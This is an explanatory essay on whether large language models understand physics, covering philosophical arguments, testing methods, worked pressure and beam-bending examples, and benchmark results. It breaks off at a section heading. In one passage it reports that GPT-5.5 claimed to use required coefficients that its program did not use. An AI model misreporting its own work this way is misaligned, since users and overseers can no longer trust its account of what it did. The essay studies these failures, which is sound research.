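# Do large language models understand physics? Evidence from engineering and physics tests

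## What it would mean for a language model to understand a physical concept

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Students, engineers and physicists ask them physics questions every day, and the answers are fluent and often right. But sometimes an answer states a law correctly and also draws a conclusion that breaks it. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether LLMs hold physical concepts or mostly reproduce the way people write about them. Physical concepts here are quantities and relations, such as pressure or acceleration, together with the rules that tie them to other quantities.

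One reason to doubt that language models understand physics is how they are trained. A computer first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This happens trillions of times. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, using example answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

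The first stage trains the network to continue sentences about pressure but doesn't directly teach it what pressure is. The network could get better at this task in more than one way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a "deflationary" view on which an LLM has in effect tallied how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a", and has done the same for sentences about physics. They reject this view, partly because the training goal doesn't determine how a network achieves it. A network can predict the last line of a worked example by memorizing the line or by doing the calculation, and both methods give the same prediction on examples it was trained on.

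### Three things one can do with pressure

The simplest test is to ask for a definition. Pressure, for example, is the force on a surface divided by the area over which it acts, and its unit, the pascal, is one newton per square metre. Thousands of books and web pages contain this definition, so a model can give it from recall alone.

Suppose a student has to calculate how much the water in an open tank adds to the pressure one metre down. The textbook formula multiplies the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) by the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and the depth, which gives 9,800 pascals. A student who has seen the same exercise with a depth of two metres can get this answer by substituting the new depth, without knowing why pressure increases with depth.

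Now suppose a limp balloon of air is tied to the floor of the tank so that it floats a metre below the surface, and the tank is in a lift accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second squared. Each layer of water must both support and accelerate the water above it, so 11.8 replaces 9.8 in the formula and the pressure from the water rises to 11,800 pascals. The atmosphere adds about 101,000 more, so the total pressure rises by a little under 2 per cent. The balloon shrinks by about the same percentage, and the string pulls harder. If the lift fell freely, the pressure from the water would vanish, the balloon would swell by nearly a tenth and the string would go slack.

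The arithmetic is no harder than in the exercise, but pressure has to be combined with Newton's second law and the behaviour of gases, and the answers about the balloon, the string and the falling lift have to be consistent with one another. Integrated understanding is knowledge whose parts agree and can be applied together to an unfamiliar case. The alternative, surface reproduction, is giving the words that usually accompany a topic without applying the relations they describe. Stating the definition is compatible with either, and solving the exercise mostly is too.

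### Whether text can carry meaning

Some critics hold that no performance on such questions could show whether an LLM understands a concept, because of the data LLMs are trained on. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, pixels or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can convey with it, and define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. A pure language model's training text contains only expressions, so they conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning even in principle, however much text it is trained on.

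In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. For an LLM in the octopus's position, "pressure" would be just a word that often appears near "force", "area" and "gauge".

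Bender and Koller's 2020 argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that photographs paired with text, or computer code paired with its inputs and outputs, could supply some of what is missing. Many current models train on images as well as text, and most train on people's judgements of their answers, so the argument in its strict form no longer describes them. But nearly all of their knowledge of physics still comes from writing, so the argument remains relevant to how much of that knowledge is connected to physical things.

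Other replies dispute the argument even for pure text. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the critics treat "understanding" as one thing when it is several. It holds that language is enough for learning structural knowledge, but that acting in the world also takes motor skills. This reply has some force in physics, because a large part of the concept of pressure consists of its relations to force, area, depth and temperature, which textbooks set out in full. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds evidence that neural networks trained separately on text and on images come to arrange concepts in similar ways. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they already grant that networks capture which words are similar in meaning and call that a weak reflection of meaning. But a reflection that preserves the relations may be enough to answer the question about the balloon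 in the lift correctly.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different objection. *AI and the limits of language*, which he wrote with Browning, argues that training on words alone will never produce human-level understanding. His favourite argument is a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered on 30 November by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. By his figures, a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has also received roughly 100 terabytes through sight. In Paris in July, LeCun said a person would need about 400,000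 years to read the text, The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because it compares amounts of raw data. LeCun grants that video is highly redundant. Text condenses what people have already seen and measured, including relations that no four-year-old has worked out by looking, such as that between depth and pressure. LeCun's case is stronger on prediction. People know that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, even though they cannot foresee each droplet, and he doubts that a system trained on text acquires this sort of expectation. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal representation of how something works that allows predictions about new situations. In remarks published by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state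 and an imagined action. His company, AMI Labs, builds such systems from video and other sensor data.

It is less clear how far LeCun's doubts extend to physics problems on paper. At a forum in Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). On the same day, according to 박 (2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he exempted mathematics and software from his claim that today's AI replays knowledge people have accumulated. Physics falls between these cases because its arguments are mathematical, but the choice of which mathematics to apply depends on what the objects are doing.

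### Understanding as ability

Understanding can also be judged by what a system does with its knowledge, regardless of where that knowledge came from. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) groups such views as ability-based accounts. One precursor is Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. Another, closer to physics, is the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping a system means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. In the tank, that means being able to say what changes when the lift falls instead of rising.

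Chen and colleagues test these views on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right on a test and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance and the formula ignores it. Few people would accept that LOOK-UP therefore understands falling objects better. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for two and a half seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. On an ability-based account, EQUATION can therefore count as understanding better, provided that the relevant ability is handling new cases rather than scoring well on old ones.

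That proviso causes trouble in practice because researchers usually measure LLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers used to compare models. A benchmark samples an ability but doesn't define it, so a model that correctly answers questions about objects falling in a vacuum may or may not do the same for a feather in a draught. A benchmark also becomes worse evidence when developers optimise for it, since a model can improve on the test without improving at the ability it was meant to sample.

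### Understanding as internal structure

Unlike LOOK-UP, EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance. Someone who thinks this is the real difference between them will want to examine the network's internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz do so using results from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal mechanism.

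Conceptual understanding requires what interpretability researchers call a feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for one thing however it is described. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for the bridge's name, paraphrases, mentions in several languages, and pictures. A single feature for pressure would similarly respond to "pascals", "force per unit area" and a description of a hissing tyre.

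A model with state-of-the-world understanding links features into facts and keeps those facts up to date. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. Its internal activity contained a record of which discs were where. In the tank example, a model would need a similar record showing that the lift, at rest a sentence ago, is now accelerating.

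Principled understanding is the highest level, at which a model uses one compact procedure instead of many separately stored cases. For example, a network trained on sums in clock arithmetic, where counting starts again after a fixed number, first memorised its examples. Later in training, it relied on converting the numbers to angles and adding them, which also worked for sums outside its training data. The equivalent for pressure would be a mechanism that computes the effect of depth and acceleration for any tank.

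Beckmann and Queloz describe LLMs as running a "motley mix" of memorised text, general procedures and heuristics all at once, and do not conclude that they understand in the way people do. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is often right but fails in identifiable cases, such as "deeper means more pressure", which holds in the tank until the lift falls freely. A model can have a sound mechanism and still answer using a shallow one triggered by a question's wording. If this is right, whether a given model understands pressure may have no single answer, even at a single point in time. It also exposes a weakness in purely internal accounts of understanding. As Chen and colleagues point out, nobody would say a person understood Newton's law of gravitation because their brain encoded it, if they commonly misapplied it.

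### Map pieces in a bag

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses an analogy to describe what LLMs seem to lack. Someone photographs small patches of a world map, puts the photographs in a bag and forgets the map. Wentworth suggests that a person would assemble the photographs into one map, while an LLM would leave them in the bag. The LLM could join three or four pieces to answer a question, but it would never notice that the pieces cannot all fit together. His evidence is a habit he has seen in mathematical proofs, where an LLM defines a symbol one way and later relies on an incompatible assumption about it. The corresponding failure in the tank example would be an answer in which the pressure rises and the balloon swells.

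Wentworth presents this as an impression and concedes that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks. Readers of the post replied that people also hold pieces of knowledge they haven't put together. One recalled a player who advised building something in a video game "as soon as possible" and then listed it near the bottom of the build order. Another pointed out that millions of people looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. These replies show that a contradiction alone doesn't prove a system lacks understanding, since physics students would fail that standard too. They are weaker against a narrower version of Wentworth's claim, that people can notice a contradiction and repair it. Beckmann and Queloz draw much the same distinction, saying that people rely on shortcuts but can override them.

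### Telling the two apart

If an LLM mostly reproduces surface patterns in text, its success should depend on how closely a question resembles common text. Familiar phrasing should help even where the physics is hard, and an odd setting should hurt even where the physics is easy. Its answers to linked questions should contradict one another, because each draws on different sentences. If it has an integrated understanding, it should find questions harder when the physics is harder, and its answers to linked questions should be right or wrong together. Its mistakes should also be consistent. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a rising lift lowers the water pressure will say both that the balloon swells and that the string loosens. Real systems may lie anywhere between these two cases, and may differ from topic to topic.

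A correct answer alone cannot show whether a model understands the physics or remembers the answer, because the test questions or answers may have been in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers gather much of that data from the web, which includes exam papers, textbook solutions and published benchmarks. A contaminated score partly measures memory, and outsiders can seldom tell how much, because companies rarely publish their training data. The direct remedy is to use unpublished questions, either written for the test or kept private. But a new question can still closely resemble many old ones, as when a tank exercise changes only the depth, so the physics has to be new as well as the wording.

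A perturbation test changes a question's numbers, wording or setting while keeping the physics the same, then checks that the answer changes only as it should. If oil of density 800 kg/m³ replaces the water in the rising lift, the liquid's share of the pressure should fall from 11,800 to 9,440 pascals. Painting the tank red should not change the answer. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) uses the same logic, comparing a model's answers to questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing. Because LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, a tester has to repeat each version several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

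Counterfactual physics tests go further by changing the laws. In an invented world where water pressure grows with the square of the depth, going from one metre to two makes the pressure from the water four times as large, so a model that answers "twice" from memory is wrong. A model that succeeds has picked up a new rule on the spot and reasoned from it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may know how pressure works in the real world but be poor at setting that knowledge aside. People also slip back into real physics when a puzzle asks them to suspend it.

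Changing the format of a question keeps the physics the same but replaces the sentences with, for example, a graph of pressure against depth, a diagram or a grid of coloured squares. This removes familiar phrasing that a model might rely on, but a model that understands the concept should still be able to apply it. A model that reads diagrams badly will fail for reasons unrelated to pressure, so a careful test also checks that the model can describe what is in the picture.

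Researchers can also inspect a model's internals. They record the network's activity and train a small separate program, called a probe, to read a quantity from it, such as the pressure at the balloon. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains information about the pressure. But the model may not use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely varies with pressure, such as the mention of depth. So the second step is to alter the internal value and see whether the answer changes to match, as the Othello network's moves did when researchers edited its record of the board. This is the most direct of the five methods, but it is the hardest to apply to the models that most people use, because their developers do not release the numbers inside them.

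## Barrel length and gas pressure: testing one concept with linked questions

A longer barrel makes a projectile leave faster, up to a point. The physics fits on half a page if the barrel is a plain tube and compressed air pushes the projectile. It also yields several questions whose answers depend on one another, so it is a convenient way to check whether a language model's statements about pressure are consistent.

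### A ball in a tube

A vessel holds 100 cubic centimetres of air at 5 bar absolute. One bar is 100,000 pascals, roughly the pressure of the atmosphere. Absolute pressure is measured from a vacuum, so a tyre gauge, which reads zero in open air, would show 4 bar. The vessel opens into a tube with a cross-section of 5 square centimetres, and a pin holds a snugly fitting ball at the near end. The air outside is at 1 bar. When someone pulls the pin, the compressed air pushes the ball along the tube and out the far end. Friction, leaks and the energy of the moving air are small enough to ignore.

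As the ball moves, the air behind it has more room. If *V*₀ is the volume of the vessel, *A* the cross-section of the tube and *L* its length, the air fills a volume *V* = *V*₀ + *AL* at the moment the ball leaves. The push lasts a fraction of a second, too short for much heat to flow in through the walls, so the air cools as it expands and its pressure drops faster than it would at a steady temperature. For air expanding in this way, pressure and volume obey

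*P* × *V*^1.4 = constant, so *P* = *P*₀ × (*V*₀ / *V*)^1.4

where *P*₀ is the pressure before release and *P* the pressure as the ball leaves, or exit pressure.

Two forces act on the ball along the tube. The air behind pushes it forwards and the outside air pushes it back, so it gains speed only while the pressure behind it is above 1 bar. Adding up the net force over the length of the tube gives the net work done on the ball:

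*W* = (*P*₀*V*₀ − *PV*) / 0.4 − *P*ₒᵤₜ × *AL*

The first term is the energy the compressed air releases, and the second is the energy used to push the outside air out of the way. All of *W* becomes the ball's kinetic energy, so its exit speed is proportional to the square root of *W*. In a 20-centimetre tube, the compressed air doubles in volume and its pressure falls to 5 × 0.5^1.4, or 1.89 bar. It releases 30.3 joules, of which 10 go into pushing the outside air away and 20.3 go to the ball.

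| Tube length | Exit pressure | Work done by the compressed air | Work done against the outside air | Net work | Exit speed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1.89 bar | 30.3 J | 10.0 J | 20.3 J | 91% |
| 40 cm | 1.07 bar | 44.5 J | 20.0 J | 24.5 J | 99.9% |
| 43 cm | 1.00 bar | 46.1 J | 21.6 J | 24.5 J | 100% |
| 60 cm | 0.72 bar | 53.2 J | 30.0 J | 23.2 J | 97% |

The ball leaves fastest if the tube ends where the pressure behind the ball has dropped to that of the outside air, at about 43 centimetres. In a longer tube the ball slows down past that point, and in one longer than about 1.4 metres it stops before it gets out.

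The American Institute of Physics applies the same model to pumpkin-throwing air cannons in *The Physics of Pumpkin Chucking*. In a real tube, friction also holds the ball back, so the best length is somewhat shorter than the formula gives.

### Three questions with linked answers

The linked questions cover how a longer tube affects the pressure before the ball starts to move, the pressure when the ball leaves, and the ball's exit speed. The starting pressure stays the same because the air is in the vessel, whatever lies ahead of the ball. The exit pressure falls. The exit speed rises until the tube is 43 centimetres long and then falls.

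Current models can solve ordinary coursework problems on this physics. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, 1,203 exercises from a standard university textbook, five times each. It solved 96 per cent of those that needed no picture, and between 91 and 94 per cent of all the exercises in the chapters on heat and gases. The textbook is famous, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. Either way, a model that made a mistake about the tube would probably still know the formula.

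A model could still go wrong by drawing on a different set of familiar sentences for each question. There seems to be no published test of language models on the tube, so the example answers here are invented. "A longer tube gives the air more time to push, so the ball leaves faster" is true for tubes up to 43 centimetres long. "The air spreads out in a longer tube, so the pressure drops" is true of the exit pressure. "Pressure builds up in a longer tube" is false, but it resembles true sentences about tyres and kettles, where someone is adding air or heat. A model that continued each question in the most familiar way might give all three answers, and each would sound plausible until someone compared it with the others.

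Other contradictions are less obvious. Suppose a model correctly gives 0.72 bar as the exit pressure of the 60-centimetre tube, then says in another conversation that a 70-centimetre tube would be faster still. At 0.72 bar, the pressure behind the ball is already lower than the outside air pressure, so another ten centimetres can only slow the ball. A model might also argue that the ball must leave a 40-centimetre tube more slowly than a 20-centimetre one because the exit pressure is lower. But exit pressure determines only whether the ball is still gaining speed as it leaves, while the speed itself depends on the pressure along the whole tube.

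### Which pressure?

A tester can also create a contradiction by asking a vague question. "Does a longer tube reduce the pressure?" has no single answer because it doesn't specify where or when the pressure is measured. Lengthening the tube from 20 to 40 centimetres leaves the pressure before release at 5 bar, but lowers the exit pressure from 1.89 to 1.07 bar and the average pressure during the push from 3.0 to 2.2 bar. The pressure as the ball passes the 20-centimetre mark is 1.89 bar in both tubes, since the air has expanded by the same amount by then.

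A model that answers "no" one time and "yes" another may therefore be right both times, if it means a different pressure each time. A tester whose answer key contains only "yes" will mark the "no" as an error, even though the fault is in the question. Experts also found this fault in published benchmarks when they re-graded them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). The best reply to the vague question is to ask which pressure is meant or to state an assumption, and a fair marking scheme gives credit for either.

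### From an example to a test

Once the questions are precise, the tester should ask each one in a fresh session, where the model cannot see its previous answers. Within a single conversation, a model can look consistent just by sticking to what it has already written. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used fresh sessions between the stages of a test with invented laws of motion. Asking all the questions in one conversation afterwards is still worthwhile, to find out whether the model notices a conflict between its answers when it can see them together.

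Repeating each question is necessary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In *QSTRBench* (2026), a set of questions about relations in space and time, the same model sometimes gave different answers to the same question at that setting. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is also weak evidence of understanding, because random guessing is right half the time.

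Repeating a question measures how consistent a model's answers are, which is different from whether they are correct. Tufino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models a test of physics concepts. When a model got a question wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, whereas students spread their mistakes over several options. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the diagrams, and asking ten times would have produced the same misreading.

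The tester learns more by changing the numbers, especially when the change reverses the answer. If the air starts at 3 bar instead of 5, the best length drops to 24 centimetres, and the ball leaves a 40-centimetre tube more slowly than a 20-centimetre one. A model that has only learned "longer is faster" will get this wrong. Doubling the cross-section of the tube halves the best length. If the whole apparatus is in a vacuum chamber, there is no best length, because nothing pushes back and the ball keeps gaining speed however long the tube is.

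The tester can change only the wording by replacing the ball with a cork and the tube with a pipe. Physics teachers usually call two problems isomorphic if solving them takes the same core concepts, according to *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026). Only experts see them as the same problem, because beginners' use of what they know depends heavily on surface features. A model that can solve the ball version but not the cork version is therefore making a kind of mistake that human beginners also make.

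The last step is to score agreement between answers separately from correctness. Lengthening the tube a little makes the ball faster exactly when the exit pressure is above the outside pressure, so a tester can check whether a model's two answers agree without knowing the right answer to either question. A model that left out the outside air would break this rule whenever the exit pressure was below 1 bar and follow it otherwise, which would point to one missing idea. Scattered violations would suggest that the two answers have little to do with each other.

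Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *LGMT* (2026) applies it to logic problems, using a program that rewrites each problem without changing the correct answer, then checks whether the model's answer changes. Six LLMs tested on 3,091 groups of linked problems contradicted themselves often enough to be a concern, particularly when the rewriting altered the symbols or the conclusion.

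Counting how often a model gets both linked questions right also helps. Suppose a model gets the exit pressure right in 80 per cent of the versions of the tube problem, and the direction of the change in speed right in 80 per cent. If its failures on the two questions are unrelated, it will get both right in 64 per cent of the versions. If both answers depend on the same understanding of how the air expands, it will tend to fail both questions on the same versions, and the figure will be closer to 80. Failures may also coincide because some versions involve harder arithmetic, so a tester would want to give the model a calculator.

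### Alice's sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known perturbation test that involves no physics. In *Alice in Wonderland*, they told language models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and asked each at least 30 times.

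Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) give the full results in the journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Its average over the four versions, 48 per cent, does not show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51, while most other models of the time averaged below 40.

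The researchers then asked how many girls the same family had in total. This question needs the same addition and has the same answer, and the models mostly got it right with every set of numbers. So the models could read the sentence, follow the family relations and add one, but they did not reliably combine these steps when the question was about the brother. The four versions also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the swings in performance, but changing the numbers or the order should not matter to anyone who has pictured the family.

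The study also looks at contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the problem became public, solved all four versions nearly every time and still did well when Bob replaced Alice. But its success rate dropped sharply on a closely related problem that included both Alice and Bob and was not yet public. To see whether leaked questions could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most versions, but still did badly on the related problem. Leakage could therefore explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

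Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did better, but their scores still swung when the numbers in a problem changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent and o1-mini 53. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70 per cent on the later problems and varied only slightly, though the researchers could not rule out leakage there. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and Nezhurina and colleagues accept that their set of problems is narrow.

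### Changing the numbers in physics problems

*ABench-Physics* (2025), by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, seemed to find a similar weakness in how models handle physics problems. The researchers took 100 problems of moderate difficulty and used a program to generate three new versions of each by changing the numbers. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true value. Across 15 models, the average score was 22.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell furthest, from 79 to 51 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75 to 53. The researchers concluded that models often rely on "superficial pattern matching".

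The scoring weakens this conclusion. A model earned credit for an original problem by solving it once, but for the altered problems it had to solve every new version. A model with a 79 per cent chance of solving any version of any problem, whatever the numbers in it, would solve all three new versions 49 per cent of the time (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79), which is close to o3's 51 per cent. For a model at 75 per cent, the figure would be 42 per cent, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53. The results show that the models were unreliable, which matters to anyone who uses them, but not that new numbers were harder than the old ones. Separate scores for each altered version would show whether they were, but Zhang and colleagues give only the combined score.

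Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026) measure the same kind of unreliability in *SymPyBench*. Their consistency score is the share of problems that a model solves in every version, where versions differ in numbers, wording or answer format. On their university-level physics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, solved 65.5 per cent of all versions but only 42.4 per cent of problems in every version. It failed every version of another 18 per cent of problems. For the remaining 40 per cent or so, it solved some versions and failed others.

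Wording had little effect on scores, at least for the three models that Imani and colleagues examined more closely. Llama 4 Maverick scored between 63.5 and 64.9 per cent on each of three phrasings. The format of the answers mattered far more. Maverick chose the right formula from four options 96 per cent of the time, but was right only 65 per cent of the time when the options were numbers. In a sample of 100 cases, the researchers traced most of the difference to arithmetic and unit conversion. Maverick therefore seems more likely to know the physics and make calculation errors than to have memorised sentences, although a choice of four formulas also gives hints.

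Changing numbers automatically can produce physically impossible problems. An example problem in *SymPyBench* asks for the electric field around a nucleus with 1.3 protons. The formula still gives an answer, and a model that objected to the question would be marked wrong.

Newer results are much steadier. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand school mathematics problems, and its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower on altered versions than on the originals. The best evidence in physics comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It uses 436 problems about the atmosphere from 13 textbooks, plus 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording. Models answered by writing short programs that a computer ran, so arithmetic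 slips hardly affected their scores. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on got 97.6 per cent of the problems right.

Neither new numbers nor new wording made a significant difference to any model in the study, including Qwen-2.5-72B, the weakest of the general-purpose models at 41 per cent. So better models are probably not the whole reason the drop in *ABench-Physics* did not reappear. The programs and the marking, which scored the altered versions without requiring a model to get them all right, are likelier explanations. Ran and colleagues say they have not ruled out some advantage from familiar problems.

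### When the usual formula stops working

A model that has memorized a method can still pass when only the numbers in a problem change. Ran and colleagues therefore built what they call traps, changing one condition of a problem so that its usual solution no longer applied. Putting the ball and tube in a vacuum chamber would be such a trap for anyone who has learned that the best length is where the pressure reaches 1 bar. For each trap, the researchers worked out beforehand which wrong number a model would give if it used the usual method.

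Several models returned exactly those numbers. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36 per cent of the traps based on problems it could solve in their original form, and the strongest failed 3 per cent. The hardest traps pushed an approximation beyond the range where it holds, and the nine together solved only 42 per cent of these. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave the predicted wrong answer. The researchers read this as a lasting weakness of frontier models. The weakness is small in the strongest model, but it persists even though that model can solve nearly every textbook problem in the set.

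Across all the models, only 2 of 48 attempts solved one ordinary problem in the collection, which was to work out how pollution from a factory spreads on a completely overcast night, using a specified set of published coefficients. On a clear night the ground cools, the air near it becomes stable, and smoke spreads slowly. Cloud prevents most of that cooling, so the air on an overcast night counts as neutral. DeepSeek-V4-pro classified it as stable because it was night, a heuristic that works only when the sky is clear. GPT-5.5 with reasoning correctly classified the air as neutral, but its program used a different set of coefficients, even though it said in its answer that it had used the required one.

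## Beams, flagpoles and pulleys: engineering questions put to chatbots

Language models can apply the usual formula to the wrong situation in engineering, as they can in environmental science. Engineers choose a formula by looking at how an object is held and where the load acts on it, and several people have published what happened when they left that choice to a chatbot. One engineer's blog records the replies of three chatbots, between 2023 and 2025, to the same question about a beam. Answering it takes two steps, both using formulas found in any textbook on structures.

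### A load halfway along a beam

A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed rigidly in place and the other end free, like a diving board or a flagpole. If a load *P* pushes on the free end of a cantilever of length *L*, that end moves by

δ = *PL*³ / 3*EI*

and tilts by an angle, in radians, of

θ = *PL*² / 2*EI*

*E* is the stiffness of the material, and *I* measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Neither depends on where the load is. Both formulas assume that the beam bends only slightly.

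The next question is how far the free end moves when the load is at the middle of the beam. The half between the wall and the load is a cantilever of length *L*/2 with the load at its end. Putting *L*/2 in place of *L* in the two formulas shows that the midpoint moves by *PL*³/24*EI* and tilts by *PL*²/8*EI*.

The outer half has nothing pushing on it, if its own weight is small enough to ignore, so it does not bend. It stays straight and continues at the angle of the midpoint. Over a length of *L*/2, that tilt carries the free end a further *PL*²/8*EI* × *L*/2, or *PL*³/16*EI*. The total is

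*PL*³/24*EI* + *PL*³/16*EI* = 5*PL*³/48*EI*

This is five sixteenths of the movement that the same load causes when it is placed at the tip. Even someone who has forgotten the formulas can tell that it has to be less, because the free end moves less as the load gets closer to the wall, and a load right against the wall would not bend the beam at all.

### Four replies to the same question

In *ChatGPT and beam bending* (2023), an engineer asked ChatGPT about a 12-foot steel beam, fixed at one end, with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) at its centre. ChatGPT used *PL*³/3*EI* for the deflection and *PL*²/2*EI* for the tilt, which apply when the load is at the free end. The correct deflection is 1.07 inches. ChatGPT's formula gives 3.43, but it also made an arithmetic error and answered 1.62. It gave the tilt as 15 degrees, about thirty times too much and inconsistent with its own deflection,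 since a beam like this whose end has dropped 1.62 inches tilts by only about one degree. When the engineer pointed out that the load was at the centre, ChatGPT apologised, repeated the same formulas and produced different numbers.

ChatGPT chose the correct formula for an easier question in the same post, about a beam supported at both ends with a load spread evenly along it. The formula is in standard beam tables, but ChatGPT mixed feet with inches and got 1.79 inches instead of 5.15. The engineer concluded that ChatGPT had picked its cantilever formulas by matching phrases such as "cantilever beam" and "concentrated load".

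The engineer, who posts as Dr. Drang (2024), next tried the AI search engine Perplexity in *Perplexity and beam bending*. Perplexity also began with the formula for a load at the tip. When told explicitly that the load was halfway along, it switched to *PL*³/8*EI*, the standard result for the same load spread evenly over the whole beam. It added that the deflection was 27 per cent higher than with the load at the free end, but it would be 62.5 per cent lower according to Perplexity's own two formulas.

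By July 2025, ChatGPT's first answer was right: in *ChatGPT and beam bending redux*, it gave 5*PL*³/48*EI* straight away. When the engineer asked how it had got there, its explanation started from the bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam at each point. The true bending moment falls from *PL*/2 at the wall to zero at the load and stays zero beyond it. ChatGPT's version stayed at *PL*/2 up to the load and only then began to fall, so the outer half of the beam would bend too.

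When pressed to finish the algebra, ChatGPT got a result that did not match its first answer. It looked for an algebra mistake, found none, and replaced the correct answer with 11*PL*³/48*EI*. The algebra was correct, but the bending moments it started from were wrong. ChatGPT also cited tables in engineering handbooks that had nothing to do with the problem. After the engineer identified the errors, it produced a derivation that was correct except for a sign.

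*Claude tries beam bending* (Dr. Drang, 2025) describes a similar response from Claude Sonnet when one of the blog's readers gave it the problem. Claude gave the right formula but, when asked to explain it, said it had made an error. Its bending moments and the conditions for joining the two halves of the beam were correct this time. But it skipped the algebra and stated the same wrong result as ChatGPT, 11*PL*³/48*EI*, which does not follow from those moments.

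The correct first answers probably did not come from the derivations that followed them. Textbooks give a general formula for a load at any distance *a* from the wall, *Pa*²(3*L* − *a*)/6*EI*, which becomes 5*PL*³/48*EI* when *a* is half of *L*. The engineer's own derivation had also been on the web for two years. A chatbot asked to explain an earlier answer writes new text, which need not describe how it produced that answer. The bad explanations are therefore weak evidence about where the right answers came from, but better evidence that neither chatbot could reliably derive the answer from the physics, at least in those conversations.

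To test whether this is common, someone has to check the working as well as the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sets out to check both in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. During preparation, the researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, so a model could also lose marks for good reasoning.

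### A pole pulled sideways

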